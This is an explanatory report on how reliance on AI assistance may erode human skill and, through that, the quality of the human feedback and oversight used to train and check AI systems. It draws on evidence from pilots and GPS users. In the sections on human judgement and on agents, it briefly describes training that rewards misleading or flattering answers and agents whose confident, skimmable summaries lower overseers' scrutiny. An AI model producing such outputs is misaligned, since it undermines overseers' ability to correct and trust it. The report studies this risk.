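# How AI Assistance Changes Human Expertise and the Quality of Human Feedback on AI

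## Deskilling, human feedback and the argument that links them

Deskilling is the decline in a person's skill when a machine takes over the work and the person practises less. Psychologists who studied automated plants and aircraft were writing about it by the early 1980s, and AI assistants have since made it an issue in medicine, programming and office work. Deskilling could also affect how AI is developed, because the companies that build AI systems depend on people to tell good outputs from bad, both during training and when they check the finished system. If relying on AI weakens the skills people need to judge its outputs, developers may end up training and checking their systems with worse judgements.

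### Losing a skill, never gaining it, and leaning on the machine

In an invented example, Ana checks translated medicine leaflets and finds 90 of every 100 mistakes on her own. Her employer buys a tool that marks suspect sentences, and she works with it for a year. When the tool goes down for a day, she finds only 75 in 100. That drop is deskilling. Ben, who joined after the tool arrived and has never worked without it, finds 50. His result reflects a failure to learn rather than a loss of skill, because the tool did the work that would have taught him. Some medical educators call this "never-skilling". *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) discusses it alongside deskilling and "mis-skilling", in which a learner picks up a flawed skill that passes for a real one.

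People can over-rely on a tool without losing any skill. On her first morning with the tool, Ana reads a sentence that gives a dose as 10 milligrams where the original has 1. The tool has not marked the error and she lets it pass, although she would have caught it working alone. Her mistake comes from automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, which in this case was in the original text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research published in February 2026, describes two forms of this bias in aviation and monitoring work: people overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they act on advice that is wrong.

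These problems need different remedies. A better screen might fix Ana's over-reliance the same day, but she would need practice to regain the 15 points she lost. Ben would need the training he never had.

### What a test has to measure

Ana's employer could test her in three ways. One is to measure her performance with the aid, which shows how well she and the tool do together. This performance can rise for years while her own skill falls, because the tool makes up for the skill she loses.

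Her performance when the aid is wrong shows whether she relies on it too much, as long as the employer also knows how people do on the same sentences without help. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) made this kind of comparison for people reviewing default judgments, which courts issue when a defendant does not respond. It counted cases in which assisted reviewers followed a wrong recommendation and unassisted reviewers got the answer right, and found a few for each requirement the reviewers checked. But the assisted reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes and gained more from its correct advice than they lost to its errors.

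The employer can't learn from either result what Ana can do alone after a year. Measuring deskilling requires testing people without the aid after a period of use, and their performance then can differ a good deal from their performance with it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help available on request, then alone again. In the last phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, against 3.86 for those who had not. Since participants chose whether to ask, some of that gap may reflect existing differences between the two groups. A second comparison avoids this problem by looking at the same people with and without help. The AI users solved 0.22 more items a minute in the middle phase than they did alone afterward.

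A before-and-after test of Ana could not rule out that the leaflets got harder that year. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) avoid this problem by comparing people who have just lost the aid with people who never had it, at the same moment. They call the difference the skilling effect. A negative difference suggests deskilling, and a positive one suggests that people learned something from the aid. Among novices, a negative difference would reflect failure to learn. They separate the skilling effect from the immediate effect of first encountering the aid, and from habituation, which is the change in how people use the aid as they get used to it. To estimate all three effects in one trial, they would give some people the aid throughout, give others none, and start or stop it for the rest on staggered dates.

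Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt at all with how behaviour changes over repeated use. Many trials assign help case by case, which can give misleading results because help on earlier cases may change the decisions the same person later makes alone. Wang and Baiocchi regard how to measure deskilling rigorously as an open question.

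### How human judgement enters an AI system

A developer first trains a base model on a very large amount of text, images or audio. People shape the model mostly in the next stage, post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this stage as highly labour-intensive, although artificially generated data is starting to reduce the labour.

Some of these people write demonstrations, which are examples of how a good assistant would answer a question, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. Others are raters, who read two of the model's outputs and record which is better. Each of these records is called a preference label. The developer uses many such labels to train a reward model, a second model that scores outputs roughly as the raters would have. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the main model produces outputs, the reward model scores them,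 and training adjusts the main model to produce outputs that score highly. The raters never see most of the outputs that training rewards, so the reward model extends their judgement, including any consistent mistakes, to cases that no person has checked.

The method depends on raters judging answers correctly. Google DeepMind researchers warn in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) that once people can no longer evaluate outputs reliably, training may reward answers that only look good, such as misleading or flattering ones. For mathematics and code, developers can often avoid this problem by rewarding answers that a program can verify.

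Developers also rely on human judgement when they check a system. People write test questions and answer keys, grade outputs, and decide whether an action was safe. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks, and they count retraining as an intervention. An oversight judgement can therefore correct a single output or change the next version of the system. Even methods that hand much of the judging to AI start from human judgement at some point. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement".

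### The argument in five steps

The claim that deskilling could make AI systems worse joins these two subjects in a chain:

1. Assistance reduces practice.
2. Less practice lowers unaided skill.
3. The people affected are those who label and review AI outputs, or those from whom developers recruit them.
4. Lower skill produces more errors in their judgements, or more errors of the same kind.
5. Those errors survive quality control and reach the model.

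No known study has followed one group of people through all five steps. The evidence comes from separate studies of different steps, and the sequence can stop at any of them.

The argument may fail at its first step, because people who use AI can keep practising. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with AI assistants, argues that how people use AI matters more than whether they have it. Assistants that withhold the answer and guide the user with questions can prevent a later loss in unaided performance, though nobody has yet shown that they leave people better off than having no AI at all. Using an assistant that makes mistakes may even provide some practice. In the comments under an online forum post, *Cognitive outsourcing and human skill atrophy*, one reader reported getting more practice at spotting failures since starting to work with AI, because it makes so many. The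 poster replied that this will last only until the errors become rare. That seems right, and it means that the most reliable assistants are the greatest threat to practice.

A skill might also survive disuse, or fade so slowly that occasional work keeps it up. The field evidence that people lose skill to AI is slight. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists one contested observational study from medicine, a template from aviation, and some small or correlational findings, with the record of earlier technologies pointing the other way. A recruit who never practised also has low unaided skill, but from failing to learn rather than from losing a skill.

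The effect of deskilling on AI feedback depends on who loses the skill. A doctor who gets worse at reading scans affects an AI model only if she labels scans for a developer or belongs to the pool from which the developer hires. Developers can look for people who still practise unaided, and they can also use fewer people. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that human oversight of every action would cost too much and that a cheaper AI judge can do much of it. It adds that such judges will be less accurate than expensive oversight and typically weaker than the systems they oversee. People still have to check whether the judge is right, so delegation leaves fewer human judgements and makes each of them matter more.

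Less skilled people can still judge an answer well if checking it is much easier than producing it, which is often the case. Someone who could not solve an equation can substitute the proposed answer and see whether it holds. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), on university mathematics, distinguishes such bounded checks from unbounded ones, for which the checker must be nearly as competent as the work's author. Judging whether a proof is valid is unbounded, at least until somebody writes the proof in a form that a computer can verify. However, people most want AI's help with unfamiliar problems and research-level arguments, where easy checks are scarce.

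The fourth step refers to "errors of the same kind" because a judge can become less useful without becoming less accurate overall. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 safety-relevant questions. Overall accuracy differed little between conditions. Groups of three raters were right 62.5% of the time without help, 61.7% with one type of AI assistance and 64.5% with another. But on the questions that the AI model itself got wrong, the raters' accuracy dropped from about 36% without help to about 21% with either type. The assisted raters shared more of the model's mistakes and so could not correct them. The comparison between conditions was observational, and it concerns over-reliance during assisted work. Nobody tested whether the raters had been deskilled.

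Quality control is the last obstacle. Developers can ask several raters about the same item, or mix in items with gold labels (carefully checked answers) to see who gets them wrong. Scattered mistakes tend to cancel out when several people vote, and the mathematics of label error shows how many a training process can tolerate. Voting does not remove mistakes that raters share, and gold labels catch those only if the experts who wrote them still have the skill. That is less certain if the experts come from the same profession as the raters and use the same tools.

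### From the control room to the AI laboratory

The first two steps of the argument come from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about the people who run automated industrial plants. She observed that designers automate a process because they think the human operator is unreliable, then leave that operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

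Bainbridge gave reasons to expect this to go badly. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, with as few actions as possible, whereas an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again, and will have to take over just when something unusual has gone wrong. People also retrieve knowledge well only if they use it often, and they build it only by acting and seeing what follows. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of her day, and she reported a concern that the systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. She was describing both deskilling and failure to learn, forty years before anyone applied these ideas to preference labels.

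Monitoring the computer was no easier, because if designers automate a decision on the grounds that human judgement is not good enough for it, the person who must assess whether the computer decided well has "an impossible task". Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice. She also pointed out that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

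The paper reports no experiment, and the operators it describes have seconds or minutes to act. Bainbridge closed by noting that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are free of time pressure. A reviewer with a day to examine one AI output is better placed than those operators, but a rater who must hurry through hundreds may not be.

The fullest application to AI oversight so far is a position paper of August 2026 by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. It is about AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own while a user approves or stops them, and its thesis is that "oversight degrades the overseer". The forum post on skill atrophy uses the term "dumb feedback" for the consequence in training, where feedback comes from people who can correct only surface mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues describe how a loop might form without anyone intending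 it. A tired or disengaged user approves an agent's plan because the explanation reads well. The developer counts the approval as a success and trains on it. Training then favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, and these make the next user less likely to look closely.

This loop is more direct than the five-step chain, because the person who uses the AI also supplies the feedback, with no recruitment and perhaps no gold labels. It is also less clearly about skill, since a tired expert who approves a plan without much scrutiny may be as capable as ever the next morning. Mitchell and colleagues call the loop a potential one and do not measure it.

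Their remedies address different steps in the chain. Regular work without AI would keep people in practice, separate reviewers would have no stake in approving the work, and planting known errors in an agent's output would show which reviewers have stopped checking. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate because operators would stop trusting it, but that loss of trust may be acceptable for a reviewer whose job is to doubt the output.

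Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for a person to assess, while an agent acts and the person has to keep up. They support this with users' own reports and a study of brain activity during essay writing, neither of which tracks people's ability to oversee AI over time. Another objection is that better-aligned systems will need less oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that alignment training itself relies on human preferences, so it is a poor guarantee if the people giving those preferences have stopped scrutinising the output. This reply is stronger than the first, but it applies less where training relies on answers that a program can check.

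The problem may show first at AI companies. Anthropic calls it the "paradox of supervision", because supervising AI takes skills that using AI may wear down. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They quote an Anthropic employee who has days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore", and an OpenAI researcher who believes that colleagues are losing both the ability and the will to take ownership of work done by models. These are personal accounts, and they may reflect having too much to read as much as losing the ability to understand it. Bodkin and colleagues propose a test of unaided understanding, in which independent auditors pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to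 explain it without AI. If they cannot, work on it stops until they can.

Other researchers have treated the whole idea cautiously or not addressed it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that weakened decision-making skills could impair people's ability to oversee AI, but calls this possibility "highly speculative". The papers by Mitchell and by Bodkin, which came out later in the year, add reasoning and testimony, but the idea still lacks measurements. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, found no papers on deskilling at the leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for keywords, so they could have missed a study that used another name for the same problem.

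## Airline pilots and cockpit automation

Airline pilots worried about losing their flying skills well before researchers tested those skills. In a 1985 survey of pilots who had recently moved to the highly automated Boeing 767, over 80% strongly agreed that the new cockpits could erode manual flying skill, and 63% thought their own had suffered. In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) reviewed this and later evidence and found plenty of opinion but few measurements. He and others then tested airline pilots in simulators with the automation turned off. Their results bear on the first two steps of the argument, that automation reduces practice and that less practice lowers unaided skill.

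### What the automation takes over

On a modern airliner, the autopilot moves the controls to hold a heading, height or path, and the autothrottle sets engine thrust. The flight director calculates which way to steer and shows this as bars on the display, but the pilot moves the controls to follow them. When pilots switch off the flight director too and decide what to do from the basic instruments, they call it flying on "raw data".

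The flight management system handles navigation. Before departure the crew enter the route as a series of points, with a course, height and speed for each stretch. The system then calculates distances, times and fuel, tracks the aeroplane's position, shows it on a map and directs the autopilot from one point to the next. A separate alerting system monitors the engines and instruments, identifies faults and lists recommended actions for many of them.

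That leaves the crew to plan the flight, program the computers and watch them. The crew should also check the results, by making a rough calculation of their own when the computer works out where to begin the descent, and by looking at the chart when it turns onto a new course. Many airlines let pilots fly by hand now and then, but policies vary. Ebbatson describes two large European low-cost airlines, one of which encouraged hand flying wherever possible while the other preferred the automation.

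### Sixteen pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator

The best-known test built on a 1971 study in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, lasted well, but their cognitive skills deteriorated significantly. Cognitive skills include remembering the steps of a procedure, picturing where the aeroplane is and recognising that something is abnormal. In Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014), NASA psychologist Stephen Casner compared hand-eye skills to tying shoes or riding a bike, whereas cognitive skills require a person to stop and think.

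Airline pilots still spend hundreds of hours a year watching computers fly, and this might be enough practice to maintain their manual flying skills. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested this with 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, 73% of them in aircraft with flight management computers. All 16 had learned to fly on raw data. Eleven still flew at least sometimes with the autopilot off and the flight director on, but only two ever turned both off to keep in practice. None practised navigating by radio beacon, the method that the flight management computer replaced.

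The pilots flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the pilot breaks off the landing and climbs away. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or went so far off course that the needle on the course indicator reached the end of its scale.

| Phase and type of error | Autopilot | By hand with flight director | By hand on raw data |
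|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: course | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Arrival: speed | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| Arrival: height | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Approach: sideways from runway path | not flown | 0% | 6% |
| Approach: above or below descent path | not flown | 0% | 13% |
| Approach: speed | not flown | 0% | 6% |
| Approach: height | not flown | 0% | 0% |
| Missed approach: course | not flown | 6% | 13% |
| Missed approach: speed | not flown | 6% | 38% |
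| Missed approach: height | not flown | 0% | 6% |

*Share of assignments with an error, from Casner and colleagues. Each figure rests on 16 to 48 assignments.*

Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots' hand-eye skills were mostly intact. They found no significant difference between the levels of automation during arrival or approach, although 16 pilots are too few to rule out a modest difference. John Hansman of MIT told Inside Science that the sample size was reasonable because such simulator studies are so expensive. That is a fair reason for using few pilots, but the estimates are still imprecise. The missed approach was the exception. Pilots flying on raw data got the speed wrong on 12 of 32 assignments, against 2 of 32 with the flight director. (The paper's text and table give this comparison in opposite directions.) Pilots on raw data also had to set the thrust themselves, in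 the busiest part of the flight.

The 16 pilots had more trouble when they had to navigate without the computer. All but one could tune a radio beacon, and all but one could fly to it, so they had not forgotten how the equipment worked. They made mistakes afterwards, when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next. Four did not start descending to a height they had just read aloud from the chart. Four never set the course for the final approach, seven missed or misplaced the point for abandoning the approach, three flew below the minimum height, and six did not fly the published heading as they climbed away. Only one pilot avoided all these errors.

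The researchers also secretly disabled the alerting system and made the pilot's altimeter, and later the pilot's heading indicator, give false readings while the copilot's instruments still worked. Almost every pilot said aloud that something was wrong. But only 69% compared the two altimeters, and 81% diagnosed the altimeter fault. For the heading indicators, 63% compared them and 56% diagnosed the fault. All five pilots who did not compare altimeters strayed from their assigned altitude.

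In the last failure, a blockage made every airspeed display wrong. Fifteen of the 16 pilots diagnosed the blockage, but 15 also followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. An aeroplane stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to keep it up. Half of the pilots set off the warning at least four times before recovering. Seven of the 16 had said they at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training, but they did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots in such training may rehearse a few familiar failures without learning how to investigate an unfamiliar one.

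### Does watching keep a skill alive?

About every two minutes during normal flight, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, about the flight more generally or about something else. The automation was meant to free pilots to think ahead, but the more of it they used, the more often they were thinking about something other than the flight. They were doing so 20% of the time on autopilot, 12% when flying by hand with the flight director and 7% on raw data.

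Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56), and mind-wandering accounted statistically for about 30% of the variation between pilots. It correlated more strongly (0.76) with the number of stall warnings during the airspeed failure. Casner and colleagues found no such link with how well pilots held their course, speed or height. They infer that pilots lose their navigation skill when they "set it and forget it" instead of following the navigation in their heads.

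That is plausible, but the data also fit a simpler explanation. The researchers recorded the wandering and the errors in the same simulator sessions, so a pilot who was distracted that day could have made more mistakes without having lost any skill over the years. Telling these explanations apart would require following pilots' habits and skills over time.

The study has no earlier measurement of these pilots either. It measured how well they flew with the automation on and off. Their training records imply that they could once navigate by beacon, but how well is unknown. The 1971 experiment has a baseline measurement, but its pilots had stopped flying altogether. Together, the two studies make a reasonable case that cognitive flying skills fade without practice and that sitting in the cockpit does not reliably preserve them.

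### Two tests of flying by hand

Other results suggest that hand flying holds up less well. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 US airline pilots flew five manoeuvres on raw data without a briefing: a takeoff, an instrument approach, a missed approach, an engine failure during takeoff, and a holding pattern, which is a loop flown around a fixed point. An examiner certified by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) graded them from 1 to 5. A 4 met the standard for an airline transport pilot's licence, and a 3 meant small deviations that the pilot quickly corrected. Average grades ranged from 3.2 for the takeoff to less than 2.4 for holding.

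Part of this may be the same cognitive weakness that Casner's team found. Holding on raw data requires a pilot to keep track of position without a map, which pilots almost never do. But approaches and missed approaches also fell below the licence standard, so trouble keeping track of position can't explain everything. The two studies also measured performance differently, and a pilot who stays within 10 knots of the assigned speed can still get a low grade from an examiner.

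About four in five of Gillen's pilots agreed at least somewhat that their instrument skills had declined, but all of them thought they could fly a takeoff with an engine failure, an approach and a missed approach on raw data. Gillen considers this a false sense of confidence. He writes that the pilots once had these skills, which their licences make likely, but he has no grades from that time to compare. More than half had either never flown an aircraft without a highly automated cockpit or had last done so over ten years before. The published figures combine these two groups, so they don't separate pilots who may have lost a skill from those who may never have fully acquired it.

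Gillen found no significant difference in grades between pilots of smaller and larger aircraft, although he had expected pilots with more recent practice to do better. In 20 hours of flying, a pilot of a smaller aircraft on short routes may make 12 to 15 takeoffs and landings, while a long-haul pilot typically makes two. He suggested that the long-haul pilots had more experience on older aircraft, which made up for their lack of recent practice, but he did not test this.

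Ebbatson measured recent practice more directly. He tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from one British low-fares airline right after they passed their annual licence check. They flew an approach by hand in a crosswind, with one engine shut down and no flight director or autothrottle. Low cloud then forced them to break off and climb away. Examiners judged that 78% flew to the standard the airline wanted and that the other 22% were tolerable but notably weaker. A second examiner independently graded 16 of the flights, and the two sets of grades agreed closely.

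The pilots reported between zero and ten hand-flown approaches in the previous month, with an average of three. Those who had flown more of them kept a steadier speed on the final approach, a correlation of 0.44 after controlling for total flying hours. Total hours did not predict performance. Long experience on older, less automated aircraft was associated with gentler use of the controls in some parts of the test, but not with more accurate flying. In this group, recent hand flying mattered more than career experience, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that hand-eye skills last without practice. The skills probably do decline, but only slightly. Casner and colleagues also saw some "rustiness", and Ebbatson's measures were fine enough to pick up small differences among pilots who had all just passed a check.

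His evidence for the effect of practice is correlational. Pilots have some choice over how often they fly by hand, and better pilots may choose to do it more often. Some told him that they risked flying badly if they turned the automation off and losing the skill if they left it on. He also compared recent practice with dozens of measures of flying, so some of the weaker results may be due to chance, although the 12 statistically significant results were all in the same direction.

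None of the three studies tested the same pilots before and after they moved to automated aircraft. That comparison is getting harder to make because the smaller aircraft on which many pilots start their careers now have automated cockpits too. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result about hand-eye skills depends on pilots having first mastered those skills, and may not hold if airlines change how they train beginners.

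### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The aeroplane was working except for its airspeed readings, and the crew lost control soon after the autopilot switched off. The official investigation by the BEA, France's civil aviation safety investigation authority, only partly supports treating the crash as a case of deskilling.

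According to the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual stall protection. The captain was resting, and two copilots were in the cockpit. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply, and the aeroplane climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. The airspeed displays were wrong for about a minute at most. The stall warning then sounded for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. Recovery required putting the nose down, but the copilot at the controls mostly held it up. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and did not recognise the stall either. The aeroplane hit the sea less than three minutes later.

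The clearest finding about skill is that neither copilot had any in-flight training in handling an aeroplane manually at high altitude, where the margin between normal flight and a stall is narrow. They had experienced stalls in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at low altitude and with the warning expected. There is also some evidence that pilots had lost skills they once learned, but it is indirect. An internal Air France review had found that some long-haul or newly trained pilots flew poorly, and it reported a "notable loss" of general aeronautical knowledge. The copilot at the controls had flown 61 hours in the previous 30 days and made one landing, but nobody had measured his manual flying skill earlier in his career.

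The BEA considers surprise natural for any crew in that situation. It finds the copilot's initial pull on the controls fairly easy to understand as an effect of shock, but could not determine why he kept pulling. Other crews who had lost their speed readings at cruising altitude had also failed to carry out the emergency manoeuvre, and almost all of those who heard a stall warning had thought it irrelevant. Because so many crews made the same mistakes, it is hard to blame one crew's loss of skill.

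All three pilots had practised handling unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season. In that exercise the only sign was that the speeds disagreed, but over the Atlantic the crew also faced a stream of warning messages, and they never connected what they saw with the procedure they had practised. Similarly, pilots in the 747 simulator who had practised instrument problems handled new ones no better.

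The design of the cockpit made this worse. It displayed no message that the computers had detected conflicting airspeeds. The flight director's bars disappeared and came back, at one point indicating a climb. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle of the wings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose could therefore restart the warning, and at least twice the copilot responded by raising the nose again. The other copilot could not easily see what he was doing, because each pilot steered with a separate small stick.

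The airspeed failure in the 747 study is roughly comparable. Fifteen of those 16 experienced pilots also reached the stall warning, but 14 lowered the nose when it first went off. Airline pilots seem to commonly get close to a stall when their speed readings are false. The Air France 447 crew's sustained failure to recover was unusual, and the BEA traces it to a combination of causes. The accident is good evidence that people can be unprepared to take over from a machine, but much weaker evidence that they once had the skill to do so.

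### Guidance without much testing

Regulators have mostly responded by advising more practice. *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) reports that in 2013 the European Union's aviation safety agency recommended manual flying exercises in regular training, and that in 2017 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots disconnect the autopilot when it was safe. Training in how to recover from stalls and other losses of control became mandatory in 2019.

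*Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit Congress requested from the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, examined whether the FAA knew how well pilots could fly. It cited an FAA estimate that automation is in use for 90% of flight time. Its main criticism, quoted in AIN's *DOT IG Stresses Manual Flying Skills, Pilot Monitoring* (2016), was that the FAA lacked a sufficient process for assessing pilots' ability to fly manually or monitor automation. The auditors interviewed managers at nine of 81 airlines, as Avionics Today's *FAA to Consider New Airline Pilot Training Requirements* (2016) reported, so they assessed the FAA's oversight and did not test pilots' skill.

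In November 2022, the FAA published fuller advice in *Flightpath Management*, which covers manual flying, managing automation, and monitoring by the pilot who is not at the controls. The draft had suggested more opportunities for manual flying, as Werfelman (2022) noted in *New Guidance for Flight Path Management*, but airlines could adapt or ignore the guidance. Leonidov writes that the rules still do not require manual practice more often than the annual check, or consistently require manual flying to be tested separately from managing automation.

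No known study shows that any of this advice has improved pilots' unaided flying. Ebbatson's correlation suggests that frequent hand flying would help pilots control speed, and Casner and colleagues cite older evidence that computer-based simulators may help maintain cognitive skills. Casner and colleagues are less hopeful about asking pilots to monitor more actively, because people find it hard to keep paying attention to a system that seldom fails.

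Leonidov's paper proposes a training programme but does not test it on pilots. It counts 73 loss-of-control events between 2010 and 2024, 41 of which involved weak manual flying, slow recognition of the problem or wrong control inputs. These categories do not separate poor skill from the effects of surprise, and the count does not show whether skill has fallen. To decide how often pilots should practise, Leonidov assumes that skill decays exponentially and cites Casner and colleagues for a 30% loss of cognitive skill over four months. At that rate, a pilot would fall below Leonidov's minimum of 80% in about eleven weeks. But Casner's team reported no such figure and did not test any pilot twice, so the rate is not based on a measurement.

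### What this means for people who supervise

Someone who reviews an AI system's work has to keep track of what the system has done, notice when something looks wrong and find out why. These are the kinds of task that the 747 pilots did worst without automation. The pilots' hand-eye skills were durable, but reviewing AI work doesn't use those skills. The pilot studies don't give a rate of skill loss even for pilots, so they can't be used to estimate how quickly a reviewer's skills would fade.

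The effect on human feedback also depends on which part of the skill weakens. The pilots nearly always noticed a failed instrument, but many did not identify the fault. Noticing a problem may be enough for a rater who only has to choose the better of two answers, but a reviewer who has to explain what is wrong with a program, or decide how to correct it, must also diagnose the problem.

Licences and confidence are poor guides to whether a supervisor still has the skill. The weaker pilots in Ebbatson's study had all just passed their check, and the pilots in Gillen's study believed they could fly manoeuvres on which they then scored below standard. An airline can test pilots' skill by turning off the automation in a simulator, and an AI developer could test reviewers' skill by having them judge work without AI help. Planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend for catching inattentive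 reviewers, would also test skill, provided that the errors keep changing. Reviewers who have learned to spot familiar errors may be unprepared for a new one, as the Air France crew were for a failure that looked different from their training exercise.

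## Satellite navigation and the sense of direction

The Boeing 747 pilots had the most trouble when they had to keep track of their own position. Drivers who follow directions from a phone leave much the same task to the device. Several research groups have asked whether people who rely heavily on GPS, the satellite positioning system behind most navigation apps, are worse at finding their way without it. The evidence that they are is suggestive at best. How much harm a decline would do depends on whether there is another way to catch the device's mistakes. The grounding of a cruise ship in 1995 shows this more clearly than the studies of drivers do.

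### A mental map or a list of turns

People navigate mainly by building a mental map of where landmarks lie in relation to each other or by learning a sequence of turns, such as left at the bakery and then second right. A commuter who knows only the turns can drive the route with little thought but gets stuck when roadworks close a street, whereas one with a mental map can work out a detour. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) explain in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* that mental maps rely on one part of the brain, the hippocampus, and learned turns on another, the caudate nucleus, which also supports habits.

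Turn-by-turn directions exercise neither method fully. The driver has little reason to build a map, because they don't need to know where anything is. Following directions is closer to learning a list of turns, but the driver doesn't have to remember the list, because the device announces each turn in time. In one experiment that Dahmani and Bohbot describe, people walked six routes with GPS and afterwards drew them less accurately than people whom an experimenter had first guided along the same routes. The GPS users had learned those routes less well, but this doesn't show whether their general ability to navigate had declined.

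### Fifty drivers in two virtual mazes

Dahmani and Bohbot looked for a lasting effect in 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove at least four days a week in Montreal. They estimated each driver's lifetime hours of GPS use from detailed questions, then tested the drivers without GPS in two computer mazes. In both mazes, paths led out from a central platform with landmarks all around.

In the first maze, drivers saw two neighbouring paths at a time and learned which one held an object. The researchers then paired the paths differently. A driver who had learned that the object lay just to the right of the pyramids could still find it, but one who had learned to go left on seeing the pyramids would go wrong. Each driver had two tries at the rearranged maze. In the second maze, drivers collected objects from four of eight paths and then had to find the other four. Afterwards they drew a map of the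 maze and explained how they had solved it.

| Measure | Lifetime GPS hours (50 drivers) | GPS hours between tests (13 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranged maze, first try | −0.22 (−0.41 to −0.01) | 0.05 (−0.60 to 0.60) |
| Rearranged maze, second try | −0.08 (−0.36 to 0.15) | −0.68 (−0.91 to −0.10) |
| Use of a mental map, from interviews | −0.20 (−0.38 to −0.02) | −0.27 (−0.77 to 0.44) |
| Map drawing | −0.22 (−0.41 to −0.02) | −0.52 (−0.79 to −0.21) |
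| Landmarks used | −0.21 (−0.38 to −0.05) | −0.32 (−0.68 to −0.05) |
| Landmarks noticed | −0.26 (−0.42 to −0.09) | −0.57 (−0.95 to 0.61) |

*Correlations from Dahmani and Bohbot, with 95% intervals. The first column of figures compares GPS use with scores, the second with the change in scores over about three years. One driver skipped the first maze.*

Drivers with more GPS experience drew poorer maps and noticed fewer landmarks, but these relationships were weak, and even the clear ones statistically accounted for only about 4 to 7% of the variation between drivers. GPS experience had no clear relation to how quickly people learned either maze. When the researchers hid the landmarks behind a wall at the end of the second maze, heavy GPS users made about as many errors as everyone else (a correlation of 0.04). This also fits the theory badly, because people who rely less on landmarks should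 have less trouble without them.

Some of the correlations could also be due to chance. Dahmani and Bohbot compared three measures of GPS habits with 11 measures of navigation and found that nine of the 33 correlations were significant. They used one-tailed intervals, which make it easier for a result in the expected direction to count as significant. They also resampled each correlation separately, which does not correct for making many comparisons, although they argue that it does.

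About three years later, the researchers invited all 50 drivers back. Only 13 came, because the follow-up had not been planned and many drivers had moved away or could not be reached. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime tended to show worse changes on three of the measures, after allowing for their first scores and earlier GPS use. With so few people, the intervals are very wide. The results for the rearranged maze also differed between the two parts of the study. GPS use was related only to the first try among the 50 drivers and only to the second try in the follow-up. The results for map drawing and landmarks used were more consistent, but they compare heavier with lighter users, so they don't show how much skill anyone lost.

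### Which came first?

Dahmani and Bohbot think it unlikely that people use GPS more because they are already bad at finding their way. If that were the reason, heavy users would rate their own sense of direction lower, but the correlation between lifetime GPS hours and self-rated sense of direction was close to zero (0.07).

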